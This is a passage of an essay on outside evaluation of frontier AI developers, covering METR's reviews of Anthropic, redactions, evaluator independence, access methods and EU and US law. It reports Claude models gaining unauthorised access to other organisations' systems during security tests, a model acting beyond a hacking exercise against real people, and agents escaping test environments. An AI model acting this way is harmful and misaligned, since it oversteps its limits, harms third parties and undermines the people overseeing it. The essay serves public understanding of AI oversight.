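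That last finding shows what a reviewer with private evidence can add, since people who read only the public report would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Limited capability is a poor basis for long-term reassurance because models keep improving. If METR had to rely on alignment evidence for the next model, it would need better evidence than this report contained, and measurements of the model's internals are one possible source.

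METR saw more in its next assessment but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question about capabilities rather than interpretability. It states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

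In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was technically consistent with the central estimate, but "roughly two" would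 have given readers a better idea of it.

Earlier reviews show how METR's role developed. For the first, in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could see what the company had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report, explained how the two reviews differed, and expected the company to change its public report accordingly.

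METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside the four companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Outside review therefore does not always involve heavy redaction, though these companies may have shared less sensitive material.

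Preparing for an outside review can expose a company's mistakes before the review begins. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

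In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet "verify" or "audit" claims about loss of control. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants more of the evidence made public so that the field can develop standards. Redacted verdicts do little to help, because other researchers can't learn from the evidence or dispute how METR weighed it.

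### How independent are the evaluators?

Readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to the company. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social connections to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

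Gyges goes further and suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but the published reviews don't fit that suggestion well. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate for ruling out misalignment, that its monitoring looked weaker in private than in public, and that it might have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably have been less critical. But METR still depends on Anthropic's permission for its next assessment, and outsiders can't tell whether it softens its criticism as a result.

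Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive without any one company's business. Operational independence is harder to achieve because the embedded team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools.

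Free use of models is a less visible form of support. An evaluator needs many model runs, which would be expensive at public prices. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Credits create less of a conflict of interest than fees, because the evaluator can't spend them on anything else, but a company could still give more of them to evaluators it liked.

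The terms of publication have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment claims. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the later agreement Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions, though it can still require redactions.

People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Bilal Chughtai, for example, left Apollo Research for Google DeepMind. A few hundred people have most of the skills in mechanistic interpretability, so banning such moves would leave evaluators short of staff. A waiting period before someone evaluates a former employer, or joins a company they have just evaluated, would be more practical, though it would still deter some applicants.

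UK AISI is independent in a different way, because the British government pays for it. But it also relies on developers' cooperation. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements for companies.

### What companies have to lose

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, but evaluators can learn secrets without them. Charnock and colleagues cite a demonstration that the probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally pass knowledge between them. Anthropic says computing and training details are commercially sensitive, and warns that malicious actors could use some of its safety information.

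Giving outsiders access also creates a risk of misuse. To find out what a model can do, evaluators often need a version that doesn't refuse requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Details of how a company's filters work would help anyone trying to get past them.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, others systematically probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An organisation that held activations or weights from several companies would attract more capable attackers.

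The most serious recent accident happened at a government institute, UK AISI, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with Anthropic's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

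This supports strict rules for evaluators, but it doesn't justify letting only companies test their own models. Anthropic's own four incidents also happened during tests, because evaluations built by an outside partner were misconfigured. Reading activations while a model answers harmless questions is also much less dangerous than letting it attack a network. Companies could reasonably offer interpretability researchers deeper access to model internals, with tighter limits on what the researchers can let the model do.

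### Ways to widen access

Supervised work on company premises suits the most sensitive material. Other industries already use document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor opens. Evaluators can question employees and see evidence that the company would never let out of the building. But few people can take part, they may grow close to their hosts, and others can't repeat their tests. Charnock and colleagues add that supervision takes up staff time, and suggest a dedicated liaison to reduce the burden.

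Remote access to model internals would let more people check companies' claims. A company could run software like NNsight on its own servers, as the NNsight team has proposed. The activations needed for a probe take up far less space than the weights, so a download limit would stop anyone from copying the weights through the interface. Activations might still reveal more about the model's design than ordinary outputs do.

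Remote users would also have to trust that the company was running the right model. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof solves this. The company publishes a kind of digital seal for its weights, then proves mathematically that a result came from those weights without revealing them. These proofs are still too slow for routine use on very large models. Secure enclaves, which process data in a protected part of a computer, can also be impractical because all parties may have to be online at the same time.

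Legal protection would help researchers who have no agreement with a company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. The promise would require little of companies and make black-box work safer. Someone planning an attack might pose as a researcher, so companies would want rules about what counts as good faith. The promise wouldn't give anyone access to model internals, so it wouldn't help outsiders check the claim about Mythos Preview.

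All these arrangements leave the company free to refuse access. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Compulsory access would fix this weakness, but it would also force companies to open sensitive systems to people they hadn't chosen. Even with access, a regulator without specialists might learn little from a model's activations.

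### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to models through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover activations, but the Commission would have to ask for them.

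The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act sets out what access signatories should give evaluators. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate. For outside evaluators, the Code calls for "appropriate" access. Its standards range from best practice through the state of the art to more innovative methods.

How much access outsiders can expect depends on how people read those terms. Charnock and colleagues match black-box access to best practice, grey-box to the state of the art, and white-box to the more innovative methods. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to make access to activations part of the state of the art now, because evaluation awareness has made shallower tests unreliable. If regulators accept Charnock and colleagues' reading, companies could meet the state of the art without letting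 outsiders study circuits. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change, so they and Apollo disagree partly about when that should happen.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could examine released models more easily than the unreleased ones that companies use internally.

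No US federal law gives outsiders comparable access. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), compares three proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
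| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banking, because evaluators would not need a company's invitation. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also addresses loss of control. So does California's Senate Bill 53, which is already law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list both measures among the frameworks that place obligations on developers.

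Anthropic has circulated its own, weaker proposal, which Politico published in October. Under it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge largely leaves companies to choose the evaluators and decide what they may see.
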